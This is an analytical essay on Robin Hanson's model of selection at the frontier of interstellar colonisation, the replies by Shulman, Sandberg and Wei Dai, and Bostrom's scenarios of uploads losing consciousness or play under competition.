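Colonists spreading from star to star might well be able to copy themselves and seldom stay near the same neighbours for long. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how selection would shape them if they kept spreading for long enough. He wanted a prediction that did not depend on guesses about the psychology of aliens or distant descendants. If the fastest colonists always occupy the outer edge, the physics of growth and travel determines how colonists behave there, whatever the first settlers wanted.

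Hanson was arguing against astronomers who thought that old civilisations must be good. Michael Papagiannis wrote in 1984 that the huge distances between stars limit growth, so only civilisations that give up material growth for non-material goals survive. The galaxy would then fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent apocalyptic weapons, so those that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least inclined to conquer it. The idea of slow, peaceful growth also suited the search for radio signals, because the galaxy could then be full of civilisations that had never reached Earth.

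These are arguments from selection too, and they support the premise Value, since on this view the aggressive do not survive. But this selection has to be extremely thorough. Sagan and Newman accepted that mutual respect must hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. Hanson (1998) explains why exceptions matter in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the sky looks lifeless. A few individuals are enough to fill an empty niche, even if everyone else is uninterested. When imperial China turned away from exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, similarly argues that the collapse of unsustainable societies can explain the empty sky only if they collapse before they colonise, and on practically every inhabited world.

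Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arise and that each independently has a 99% chance of staying at home. The chance that all of them stay is about 0.004%. The argument about weapons also weakens once colonists have left. A war can kill everyone on a planet, but to end a civilisation spread over a thousand stars it would have to reach every colony.

Expansion may still be less attractive than Hanson supposed. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that interstellar travel will never be cheap under known physics, and that the costs of European colonialism seem to have outweighed its benefits. Wiley thinks selection favours civilisations that expand, but allows that fast expansion may be feasible across a planet and not between stars. Hanson's model assumes that fast expansion between stars is feasible.

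### Seeds, oases and property

In the model, space is nearly empty except for scattered oases, such as stars, where a colony can find resources. A seed is a vessel that can land at an oasis and grow into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. The leading edge is the outermost part of the expansion, where almost every oasis is still uncolonised.

Four assumptions let selection take over at the leading edge. Colonists have varied values, or values that can mutate. Each colony is independent enough to act on its own values. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each goes to the first seed that lands there. Different waves of colonists start far enough apart for many generations to pass before they collide. To simplify the mathematics, Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that each seed flies much farther than the distance between neighbouring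 oases.

After Hanson announced a draft on an e-mail list in March 1998, the programmer Wei Dai questioned the assumption about property there. He imagined colonists attacking the descendants of anyone who had broken the rules. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that cheats who had got ahead of the wave might not care. Property rights could only slow the wave down, so catching someone who ignored them would mean going faster than everyone else, and the resources needed to do so grow roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead.

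He also gave a more practical reason for studying a frontier without property rights. He could predict what colonists there would do and value from selection alone, whereas with property rights their behaviour would depend on their values, which he did not know how to predict. That is a sensible reason to analyse the case without property rights first, but it doesn't make that case more likely.

### The fastest speed a lineage can sustain

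Suppose that a colony stays at an oasis for a time $s$ and gathers resources $R(s)$, not counting the fixed cost of a launching facility. Each seed costs $C$ to launch. Dust grains, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds in flight, so let $A(x)$ be the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive a flight of distance $x$. At the leading edge, where free oases are plentiful, the expected number of daughter colonies is

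$$G=\frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}.$$

If seeds fly at speed $v$, a generation takes $T=s+x/v$, and the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$. Launching early gives a short generation but few seeds. Flying far covers more ground but loses more seeds on the way. Hanson's condition for the leading edge is that colonists choose the hop, the stay and the design of their seeds to

$$\text{maximise }\frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\geq 1.$$

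A lineage with $G$ below 1 shrinks and eventually dies out. A lineage with $G$ above 1 can be overtaken by a variant that launches slightly earlier or flies slightly farther. The variant has fewer surviving daughters per colony, but still enough to sustain itself. Its descendants become the new leading edge, and other variants can overtake them in the same way until $G$ falls to 1. At that point, on average, exactly one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony, however rich the oasis was.

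Tough seeds are therefore very valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, $A$ grows exponentially with distance, and a seed that is twice as tough faces half the risk per light-year. The number of seeds needed for one survivor then falls from $A$ to $\sqrt{A}$. A colony that would have to launch a trillion plain seeds could instead launch a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. For each doubling of toughness, a colony would therefore accept using up to $\sqrt{A}$ times the resources per seed, where $A$ is the number of seeds needed before that doubling.

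The same condition determines when colonists leave. If the risk per light-year is constant, they launch only after growth at the oasis has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by waiting. Human economic growth has historically tended to speed up, so Hanson concluded that descendants who already had frontier values would not leave the solar system in earnest until that trend reversed.

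### A toy case

The figures in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from Hanson. Let a colony's resources grow as $R=s^3$, with $s$ in years, and let each seed cost 1,000 units. Let mortality be $A=e^{0.1x}$, with $x$ in light-years, and let seeds fly at half the speed of light, $0.5c$. Setting $G=1$ gives the shortest stay that keeps the lineage going,

$$s=10\,e^{x/30},$$

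so the lineage advances at

$$\frac{x}{T}=\frac{x}{10\,e^{x/30}+2x}.$$

This speed peaks at $x=30$. The fastest-spreading colonists fly 30 light-years per hop, stay about 27 years and launch 20 seeds, of which 19 fail. Each hop takes 60 years, so a whole generation takes about 87 years and the frontier moves at about $0.344c$. Shorter hops waste time on repeated stays, and longer ones require too many seeds.

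| Strategy | Hop (light-years) | Stay (years) | Seeds launched | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hops | 10 | 14 | 2.7 | 0.295c |
| Best hops | 30 | 27 | 20 | 0.344c |
| Long hops | 60 | 74 | 403 | 0.309c |
| Best hops, half of resources spent on living well | 30 | 34 | 20 | 0.318c |

The colonists in the last row use half of their resources for music, comfort or anything else that does not help to launch seeds. They have to stay seven years longer to launch the same 20 seeds, and after 10,000 years they are about 260 light-years behind. If they instead leave after 27 years like everyone else, they can launch only ten seeds, and their number halves in every generation. After ten generations, only about one of a thousand such colonies would remain.

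Over long distances, even small luxuries can delay a lineage by generations. One that uses only 1% of its resources on living well moves about 0.1% more slowly. Over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way's disc, it arrives some 300 years late, which gives faster colonists time for more than three further generations.

The model contains no term for anyone's welfare. Selection at the frontier removes uses of resources that do not increase speed, but a colony loses no speed by enjoying the work of building and launching seeds. The conclusion that the frontier would be a bad place to live therefore needs a further premise, that a good life uses resources that could have gone into seeds. This is plausible for leisure and art but less obvious for consciousness, a question Bostrom took up when he drew on Hanson's model.

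### What burns and what is left

A commons is a resource that nobody owns and anyone can use, such as a shared pasture. Hanson's cosmic commons is the unclaimed matter and energy of the universe. The usual worry about a commons is that each user takes too much because most of the harm falls on the others. In Hanson's model, each colony converts its oasis into seeds as fast as it can, and almost all of the seeds perish on the way.

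Yet Hanson expected colonists to leave some resources unused. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Frontier colonists want resources that support rapid growth. They would not undertake huge engineering projects, such as enclosing a star to collect all its light, if the benefits took too long to arrive. The wave can also occupy only a limited share of the oases, because once nearly all those in a region are taken, a seed is too unlikely to find a free one to be worth sending.

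Hanson used this prediction to explain an astronomical puzzle. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light, whereas the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had expected a colonisation wave to exhaust all material resources. On Hanson's model, a wave could have passed through this part of the galaxy long ago and left the solar system as an untouched oasis. He suggested that, if so, astronomers should see a wall of colonising activity at some distance and find that resources suited to fast growth are scarcer than they would expect from physics. They might also find abandoned mines or the wreckage of failed seeds.

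The paper's title nevertheless suggests general destruction, and some readers took it that way. Ćirković describes an expanding front of industry around a "largely exhausted volume of space" and identifies this with Hanson's scenario. Hanson's summary of the March draft partly supports that reading, since it predicts many used-up oases as well as lone survivors. But the paper never estimates what fraction of all resources the wave would destroy, and the fraction could be tiny. In the toy case a colony stays 27 years, so if it lived on starlight, it could use less than three billionths of the light a Sun-like star emits over its lifetime. Colonists who could turn matter directly into energy might use far more.

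The prediction for the region behind the frontier is worse news for anyone who hopes for a good future. Most of the colonised universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, where accidents have left some colonists stranded. Hanson assumes that these colonists keep their ancestors' preferences. They would therefore ignore the resources that remain around them and hurry after the frontier, he writes, "rather than staying behind to build stable long-lasting civilizations".

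The biochemist Eugene Leitl (1998), writing in the same e-mail thread, objected that mutation among the pioneers would produce "squatters", who would settle behind the front and restructure whole solar systems. He thought a single squatter could multiply across a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and leave artefacts too large to miss. Hanson called this plausible and said he had not modelled it. In the July version of the paper, he admits that slower waves are perhaps its most serious omission. A second wave might live on what the first one left. If it moves at 79% of the first wave's speed, it covers about half the volume, because $0.79^3\approx 0.49$. The colonists who spent half their resources on living well would cover more, about four fifths of the volume, so although they lose the frontier, the model does not show that they also lose the interior.

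By September, in *The Great Filter*, Hanson himself expected squatters or something like them. He predicts there that an expanding civilisation would fill almost every niche that contains usable matter or energy, and he concludes from the untouched state of nearby space that no such wave has passed through it. This is hard to reconcile with the July paper, which treats unused resources as compatible with a past wave. The difference matters for value because, if latecomers use the leftovers, much depends on what they are like, and selection for speed doesn't determine that.

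*Burning the Cosmic Commons* seems never to have been published in a journal. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, told the same list that it was under revision for the planetary science journal *Icarus*, but researchers were still citing it as a preprint nearly two decades later.

### Spreading first and living well later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, asked how much of an advantage the fastest colonists would have. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time: the Locusts, who care only about expanding as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians, who want to turn star systems into many rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts at colonising space. If the Locusts instead inevitably took nearly everything, the future would contain little of value.

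His reason is that the Eudaimonians can postpone the happy lives. Their probes behave like Locust probes until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start to use resources for welfare. Until then, their only extra burden is the instruction to switch. A probe needs vast stores of data anyway for navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might take up a billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts have travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random differences in the distances between stars would have a much larger effect than that.

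Hanson's selection effect depends on a race so long that any handicap eventually eliminates a competitor. Shulman replied that the real race is finite, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years can ever be reached. He also expected digital colonists to mutate far less than animals, since they can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors.

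Another reason selection at the leading edge would not remove the Eudaimonians' plan is that the plan takes effect only in colonies that have no chance of contributing to the frontier. Apart from the minute resources needed to store it, it makes no difference to how fast the lineage moves. Someone designs this kindness before the launch, so it doesn't have to arise by chance, as a painless death for Yudkowsky's elephants would.

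The same reply applies to the toy case. The lineage that spends half its resources on living well falls behind because it does so at the frontier. If it delays this spending until it has no frontier left to reach, it can expand at $0.344c$ like its rivals.

One person who replied to Shulman accepted the argument for colonists who control a large part of the initial frontier, but warned that the strategy takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought self-control easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being. Another commenter raised harder problems. The Eudaimonians have to keep their values through every copying and defend their systems against attackers who put all their resources into weapons. At the start, someone also has to provide the resources for the happy lives without benefiting from them. And if probes can suffer, the 19 failures out of 20 in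 the toy case count morally too. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson also considered colonists who settle down behind the front.

The argument shows that speed and eventual value are compatible. This makes the strong claim harder to defend, because the existence of a race is no longer enough to show that valuable things lose. But the argument depends on somebody with good values entering the race early and in force, so it doesn't support the expectation that the process will turn out well by itself.

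### Long hops and few generations

Hanson's colonists go through enough generations for selection to have a large effect. At 30 light-years per hop, the toy lineage goes through more than 3,300 generations on a journey of 100,000 light-years. Over that journey, a variant that leaves 1% more descendants per generation than its rivals would increase its numbers relative to theirs by a factor of about 250 trillion.

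Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 paper *Eternity in six hours* describes a way to settle the universe in very few generations. A civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-replicating probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe that arrives repeats the process for the stars around it. After these two rounds, the variant with the 1% advantage has gained about 2%. Two rounds are too few for selection to replace the founders' values, so whatever they programmed into the probes will largely determine what happens where the probes arrive.

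Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, acknowledges that the two of them had not optimised their plan for speed, so colonists who compete with one another might do something else. He therefore worked out what a race would cost. Suppose that a civilisation can turn matter entirely into energy, and that it builds probes from a fraction $f$ of the resources it has set aside, and uses the rest to accelerate them. The probes then reach a speed of

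$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

If half of the material goes into the probes themselves, they travel at $0.87c$. With a tenth, they reach $0.995c$, and with a hundredth, $0.99995c$. Past a certain point, more energy adds almost no speed, and fast probes also have to survive the dust and radiation they run into. By Sandberg's figures, the mass-energy of one solar system could send about $5\times10^{19}$ kilograms of probes, nearly a thousandth of the Moon's mass, to each of ten billion stars in the galaxy at 96% of the speed of light.

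Some stops on the way make sense. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away at $0.83c$ and takes 240 years. A poorer group that can manage only $0.55c$ would need 361 years, but if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. Stops also help on journeys between galaxies, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. At $0.5c$, a probe that accelerates once can reach a distance of 1.24 billion parsecs (about 4 billion light-years), and one that accelerates again every billion years can reach 2.31 billion parsecs. Even then, stopping once every billion years leaves few generations for selection to act on.

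A defender of Hanson could answer that colonisers making long hops could lose to faster competitors. A single probe sent to a galaxy like the Milky Way needs tens of thousands of years to spread across it. A swarm that had multiplied on the way could arrive all over the galaxy at once and take most of it. But the swarm would have to collect matter in flight and accelerate it to its own speed, and might lose more than it gained by doing so. Hanson's conclusion about values depends on the fastest way to travel involving many generations, which nobody has shown.

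Sandberg concluded that even very aggressive settlement would use only a small part of the resources within reach, with two exceptions. Colonists might launch enormous numbers of probes through a region so dangerous that few survive, or competitors who have all reached the highest possible speed might keep launching more probes in the hope that one arrives first. He also warned that colonists separated by great distances can no longer coordinate, so bad rules at the outset could still lead to major waste. Resources might be worth vastly more in the far future, when lower temperatures will allow more computation with the same energy, and by his estimate using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$. He assumed throughout that an owner's claim to resources is secure, because any owner could destroy them before an invader took them. If that is wrong, the resources used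 in fighting have to be added.

### Borders and relativistic races

In the 1998 thread, Wei Dai questioned who would be racing whom, suggesting that colonists with a common ancestry might hold large stretches of the frontier and could respect one another's claims. Hanson answered that each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. Dai (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that the pressure to race would then apply only at the borders, so the regions might concentrate their resources there and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

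Dai's argument is stronger if the regions are large. Doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies the area of its border by four and its volume by eight, so the share of its resources close to a rival falls by half. But this supports Dai only while the colonists inside a region remain united. If their values keep mutating, as Hanson assumed, new borders will form within the region.

In a much later online discussion, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai argued that settlement could be wasteful even without mutation. The discussion concerned the idea that a group with good values can keep its share of the universe by copying its rivals' best strategy, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do when they imitate the Locusts. Dai objected that the total can shrink even if the group keeps its share. If both sides use up resources to get ahead, each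 may end up with half of a much smaller total.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that they would burn much. He thought, without great confidence, that a small fraction of resources could send an absurd number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. Dai answered that the energy a probe needs grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. Both statements are correct. Over 100,000 light-years, going from $0.99c$ to $0.999c$ takes three and a half times as much kinetic energy and saves 910 years. Going on to $0.9999c$ takes more than three times as much again and saves only 90. If the first to arrive takes everything, even 90 years may be worth the extra energy, but Sandberg's limits from dust and radiation would eventually rule out going any faster.

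Dai then moved the contest from speed to numbers. Colonists who cannot go any faster can still send more ships, including warships. He proposed a small game in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A burns an amount $c_A$ of what it owns, player B burns $c_B$, and each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it has burned. Player A ends up with

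$$U_A=0.5-c_A+\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}.$$

At equilibrium, each player burns 0.25, half of what it started with, and they split the second galaxy evenly, so both finish with 0.75. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, both would have finished with 1. By the same calculation, ten players who each start with a tenth of the first galaxy burn even more of it, nine tenths in total.

This is a clear example of how competition can waste resources without changing anyone's values. Its result depends on the assumption that burning more always wins a larger share. That might be true of a war over a star system, where more ships usually help. It is much less convincing for an unopposed race, where a thousand extra probes with the same top speed would mostly reach systems that one probe could have claimed. The game also leaves out defence, and attackers have less reason to burn resources if Sandberg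 is right that owners can make conquest pointless.

### Speed is not the only thing selection can favour

Later models of expanding civilisations keep Hanson's basic idea but qualify it. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compares strategies by the volume a civilisation finally controls, which depends on more than the speed of its probes. One strategy always beats another if its probes are faster and it takes less time to fill the places they reach. If its probes are faster but it takes longer to fill those places, the ranking can change over time. A long delay after arrival becomes a greater disadvantage as the universe becomes crowded, so a strategy that does better among early civilisations may do worse among later ones.

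Hanson returned to the subject in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), written with several co-authors. The paper models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and indefinitely and visibly change the regions they occupy. It repeats the claim that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to such selection, and adds that local halts rarely stop a spread over very wide scales without wide coordination. But it allows that any one civilisation may have "only a tiny chance" of entering a phase in which internal selection keeps up rapid expansion.

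A tiny chance that any given civilisation will expand without limit is enough for their purpose. In a universe with many civilisations, the few that do so will hold most of the occupied space, and a distant astronomer would notice them and miss the rest. The strong claim works as a forecast about the descendants of one particular species only if that species' own chance is large.

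## Minds without experience or enjoyment: Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's model leaves open whether the fastest colonists would be conscious or enjoy their lives. Bostrom took up that question in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he circulated in draft in 2001 and published in 2004. He asked whether everything people value could disappear even if complexity and intelligence kept growing and there were no sudden catastrophes, such as pandemics or nuclear wars.

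Bostrom objected to the Panglossian view that past success gives good grounds for expecting more. He argued that the past success may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, it may not last. He claimed only that there is no strong reason to think future conditions would favour further success, or to think they wouldn't.

### What a long record of success can show

Bostrom supported the first objection with the observation selection effect. Even if life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, every observer looks back on a long history of success.

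Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let Easy be the hypothesis that life goes on to produce observers on 90% of the planets where it begins, and Hard the hypothesis that it does so on only 0.1%. Let $E$ be the evidence that an observer sees a long history of success. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{Easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{Hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{Easy})}{P(E\mid \text{Hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{Easy})}{P(\text{Hard})}.$$

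If somebody had picked Earth at random from all the planets where life began, the probability of seeing such a history would be 0.9 on Easy and 0.001 on Hard. That 900-to-1 ratio would raise a person's confidence in Easy from 50% to 99.9%. But no observer can live on a planet where life failed early. If $E$ is certain on both hypotheses, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the person stays at 50%. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out the same calculation for the origin of life, following the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument.

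Treating $E$ as certain on both hypotheses requires an assumption about what people may infer from their own existence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) compares two such assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, every member of that class sees a history of success, so the record favours neither. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy produces 900 times as many planets with observers as Hard, so the odds return to 900 to 1 in favour of Easy. Bostrom's objection therefore requires self-sampling without self-indication.

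Few people are comfortable with everything that self-indication implies. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a version of Hard on which only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Even if all the other evidence made this version a trillion trillion times as probable as Easy, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. The assumption also supports belief in progress less than it first seems to, because it favours Easy just as strongly for a person who has never heard of fossils, so its support for Easy doesn't come from the long fossil record.

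Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that avoids this bias toward crowded universes. They multiply the probability that a particular person exists by the probability that this person, out of all observers, is the one doing the reasoning. The first factor grows with the number of observers and the second shrinks, so a larger population gets no automatic advantage. They conclude that life could still be rare, even though it seems to have begun soon after the Earth formed, which looks like a sign that it begins easily.

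Bostrom's objection also works only if life began on many planets. If it began on 10,000, the chance that observers evolve somewhere is still 99.995% under Hard. If it began on only ten, that chance is about 1%, and the existence of any observers favors Easy by about 100 to 1. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) similarly finds that what people can infer about the origin of life depends heavily on how many habitable planets there are.

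Baak and Snoek (2026), following the physicist Daniel Whitmire, raise a different challenge in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. They argue that Carter should have asked how probable life on Earth was before it began. A coin that has landed heads many times in a row is probably two-headed, even though the heads have certainly happened. But someone watching the coin would also have seen tails if it had landed that way. Suppose that ten tosses take place in each of a million rooms, and that a person wakes up only in the rooms with ten heads. Anyone who wakes will find ten heads, whether the coin was fair or two-headed. Self-sampling and self-indication disagree about whether waking up at all is evidence for two-headed coins.

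Baak and Snoek reject, at 95% confidence, any theory that predicts fewer than 0.051 communicating civilisations in the observable universe, because under such a theory humanity would have less than a 5% chance of having company or of existing at all. This limit is low enough to allow theories on which intelligence is extremely rare. It is also less secure if the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, since observers could then be almost certain to arise somewhere.

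Some evidence is free of the selection effect. Observers must have ancestors who evolved intelligence, but they need not find other intelligent animals on their planet. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom count such cases as evidence that part of the path to intelligence was easy. They warn that the ancestor we share with octopuses already had nerve cells, which may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and that no other living lineage has reached a human level of intelligence.

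### Whether intelligence needed improbable steps

Carter also argued from the fact that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligent observers usually evolved in far less time than that, he reasoned, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. It would be a strange coincidence if the usual time happened to match the lifetime of a star. He concluded that observers usually take far longer to evolve, and that on most planets the star dies first.

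He supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. With $n$ hard steps, the probability of completing them all by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. On the few planets that succeed before the time runs out at $\tau$, the average time of success is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\tau.$$

With one hard step, humans would appear on average halfway through the available time, which is about where we would be if the Earth stayed habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. In more recent models, land plants or the whole biosphere die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years. That puts humans 70 to 80% of the way through the available time, which fits two to four hard steps better.

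Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable. But the first lineage to succeed may have taken over the niche and kept others out. It may also have changed the planet so much that the event could not happen again, as oxygen-producing microbes did when they destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

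Other lineages may have died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that a cell with a nucleus had turned a captured microbe into a permanent photosynthetic organ only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised a second origin.

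In this alternative account, humans appeared late because the Earth took that long to become habitable for them. Mills, the lead author, told Reuters that the hard steps "may not actually exist", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*. He and his colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter's model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. Researchers are still looking for bottlenecks, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, a pair close to the one Carter first suggested.

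If Mills and colleagues are right, the rise of intelligence was not mainly luck, which would make Bostrom's first objection much weaker and support the premise Cause. His second objection, which takes up most of his paper, grants for the sake of argument that the rise was not mainly luck.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

The first scenario begins with uploads, which are minds copied from brains and run as software. Bostrom tells it as a story, but it can be reduced to four premises.

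1. Engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs and to connect them to parts of other minds.
2. These specialised modules do most jobs more efficiently than a whole human-like mind.
3. Uploads that hire modules therefore prosper and spread at the expense of those that do everything themselves.
4. A mind that has outsourced enough is no longer conscious, and neither are the modules or the larger systems they form.

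If all four are true and nobody interferes, the economy ends up with no conscious being in it.

Nobody in the scenario has to want this outcome. An upload first buys time from a company that specialises in arithmetic instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Next it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and finally one to examine its goals and make its decisions. Each purchase makes sense for an upload that has to earn a living. Some uploads prefer to use their own abilities, much as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but these uploads can't afford to do so if the market is harsh enough.

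Bostrom notes that the second premise could fail if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it had grown up with, and both had to fit a particular decision-making module. The most efficient unit would then be about as large as a human mind. Economists similarly explain that companies exist because doing a job internally can cost less than finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier. But Bostrom argues that human minds may be a good design only for brains made of neurons. Software can copy a module at will and send huge amounts of data between minds, so its best design may be quite different.

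He supports the fourth premise with present-day comparisons. A multinational company is more complicated than any of its employees, but people generally assume it has no feelings of its own and close it down without remorse when it stops being useful. A surgeon who removes a small part of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy does not wrong that part. A future full of such things, some larger than a person and some smaller, could have enormous wealth and advanced technology, but Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society" because nobody would be there to benefit.

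These comparisons show that a complicated and useful system can lack experience, but not that a market of modules would. A brain is also made of specialised parts, none of which is obviously conscious alone, yet the whole brain is conscious. If modules exchanged information as quickly and closely as the parts of a brain do, the whole system might be conscious too. Defending the premise therefore requires a reason to expect efficient systems to be organised more like a company than like a brain.

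### All-Work-And-No-Fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers may remain conscious, but they lose the activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes, music, sport and friendship. People enjoy these because enjoying them helped their ancestors reproduce. In a future economy it may no longer do so, and play takes time away from work. If workers who never play can make more copies of themselves, a taste for play will become rare.

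Bostrom imagines repetitive work that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The scenario doesn't require modules or a solution to the puzzle of consciousness. It does assume both that play has stopped being useful and that it uses up time or resources, since a worker whose play used up neither would not fall behind. The scenario leaves open whether the work itself would be miserable, dull or absorbing.

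*Technology will destroy human nature*, a 2012 essay by Kaj Sotala, treats both scenarios as cases of a more general process. Sotala argues that present human traits are useful because of limits on what people can do, and that technology removes these limits one after another. He compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied a virus's RNA with everything it needed for copying. The RNA no longer had to build a protective coat or infect a cell, so strands without the instructions for these tasks copied themselves faster and took over. By Sotala's account, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220 after 74 generations.

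The experiment clearly shows selection discarding what is no longer useful. But it is a poor guide to what an economy would discard, because the RNA only had to copy itself, while a worker has to produce something that others will buy. Human development has so far run in the opposite direction, as one reader commented, but Bostrom had a reason to think that the last few centuries are unrepresentative.

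### Why present comfort is weak evidence

People in rich countries enjoy far more leisure than their ancestors did. Bostrom argued that this does not show that competition and enjoyment go well together, because people are not currently under much pressure to reproduce as fast as they can, and their desires do not match what selection now favors. Couples who could afford ten children, for example, choose two. If technology stopped advancing, he expected people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or a dislike of contraception.

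Culture could have the same effect faster. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Christian group opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average according to a 1953 study. If every child grew up, stayed in the group and had a family of the same size, the group would multiply by 4.5 in each generation. Starting from one person in 100,000, it would outnumber everyone else after eight generations if the rest of the population stayed the same size. Hutterite families have since become smaller, so a custom that favours large families may not last long enough to become dominant.

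Biology also slows human population growth, because a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Average income can rise as long as the economy grows faster than the population. This is why incomes over the last two centuries have not followed the prediction of the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that extra income would lead people to have more children until wages fell back.

Uploads would remove the biological brake, since a copy is adult from the moment it starts to run. Suppose that the number of uploads doubles every day and the economy doubles every 30 days. After 30 days the economy is twice as large and the population is $2^{30}$ times as large, so income per head has fallen by a factor of

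$$\frac{2^{30}}{2}=2^{29}\approx 537\text{ million}.$$

An upload that had earned 50,000 dollars a month would now earn less than a hundredth of a cent.

No real population would get that far, because every copy needs a computer to run on. If an upload can survive on a thousandth of its original income, growth has to stop after about ten days. Bostrom expected resource limits to push average income down until uploads could seldom afford to copy themselves. A guaranteed income would not help if anyone could make unlimited copies that were all entitled to it. Settling other stars would not help either, because even a region expanding at the speed of light grows only eightfold between its thousandth and two-thousandth years, which is three doublings in a millennium.

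A few uploads could bring this about even if most people had no wish to copy themselves. If only one upload in a million did, and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber all the other uploads after 20 days. Laws or agreements against copying might help prevent this.

Poverty of this kind need not mean misery, however. For an upload, a subsistence income pays for hardware and electricity, and software can be comfortable at little extra cost. The population argument therefore supports the premise that selection will be strong, but it does not show that strong selection eliminates enjoyment.

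### Display and play as signals

Many seemingly useless traits and behaviours already exist despite strong competition. Peacocks grow enormous tails, and people write poems, give parties and once went to the Moon partly for prestige. Biologists explain many such displays as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock, for example, can sustain such a tail. Play and conscious minds might therefore survive among advanced beings because they advertise some other quality. Bostrom took this hope seriously but gave three reasons not to rely on it.

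Bostrom first observed that many natural displays exist to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads would therefore not need a display like the peacock's tail to attract mates, but those seeking allies or customers would still have reason to advertise their qualities.

Bostrom then argued that there may be more efficient ways to prove a quality. A bank judges a borrower's wealth by looking at his accounts, not his watch. Auditors might one day inspect an upload's mind and certify that it is honest or skilled. This reply works best for qualities that an auditor knows how to measure, and is less convincing for originality or good judgement, which people often recognise only by seeing what someone does with them.

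Bostrom's remaining reply was that costly signals can be worthless or harmful. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men may join gang fights to look tough. He wondered whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Selection for a signal depends on how hard it is to fake, and such signals need not be beautiful or pleasant.

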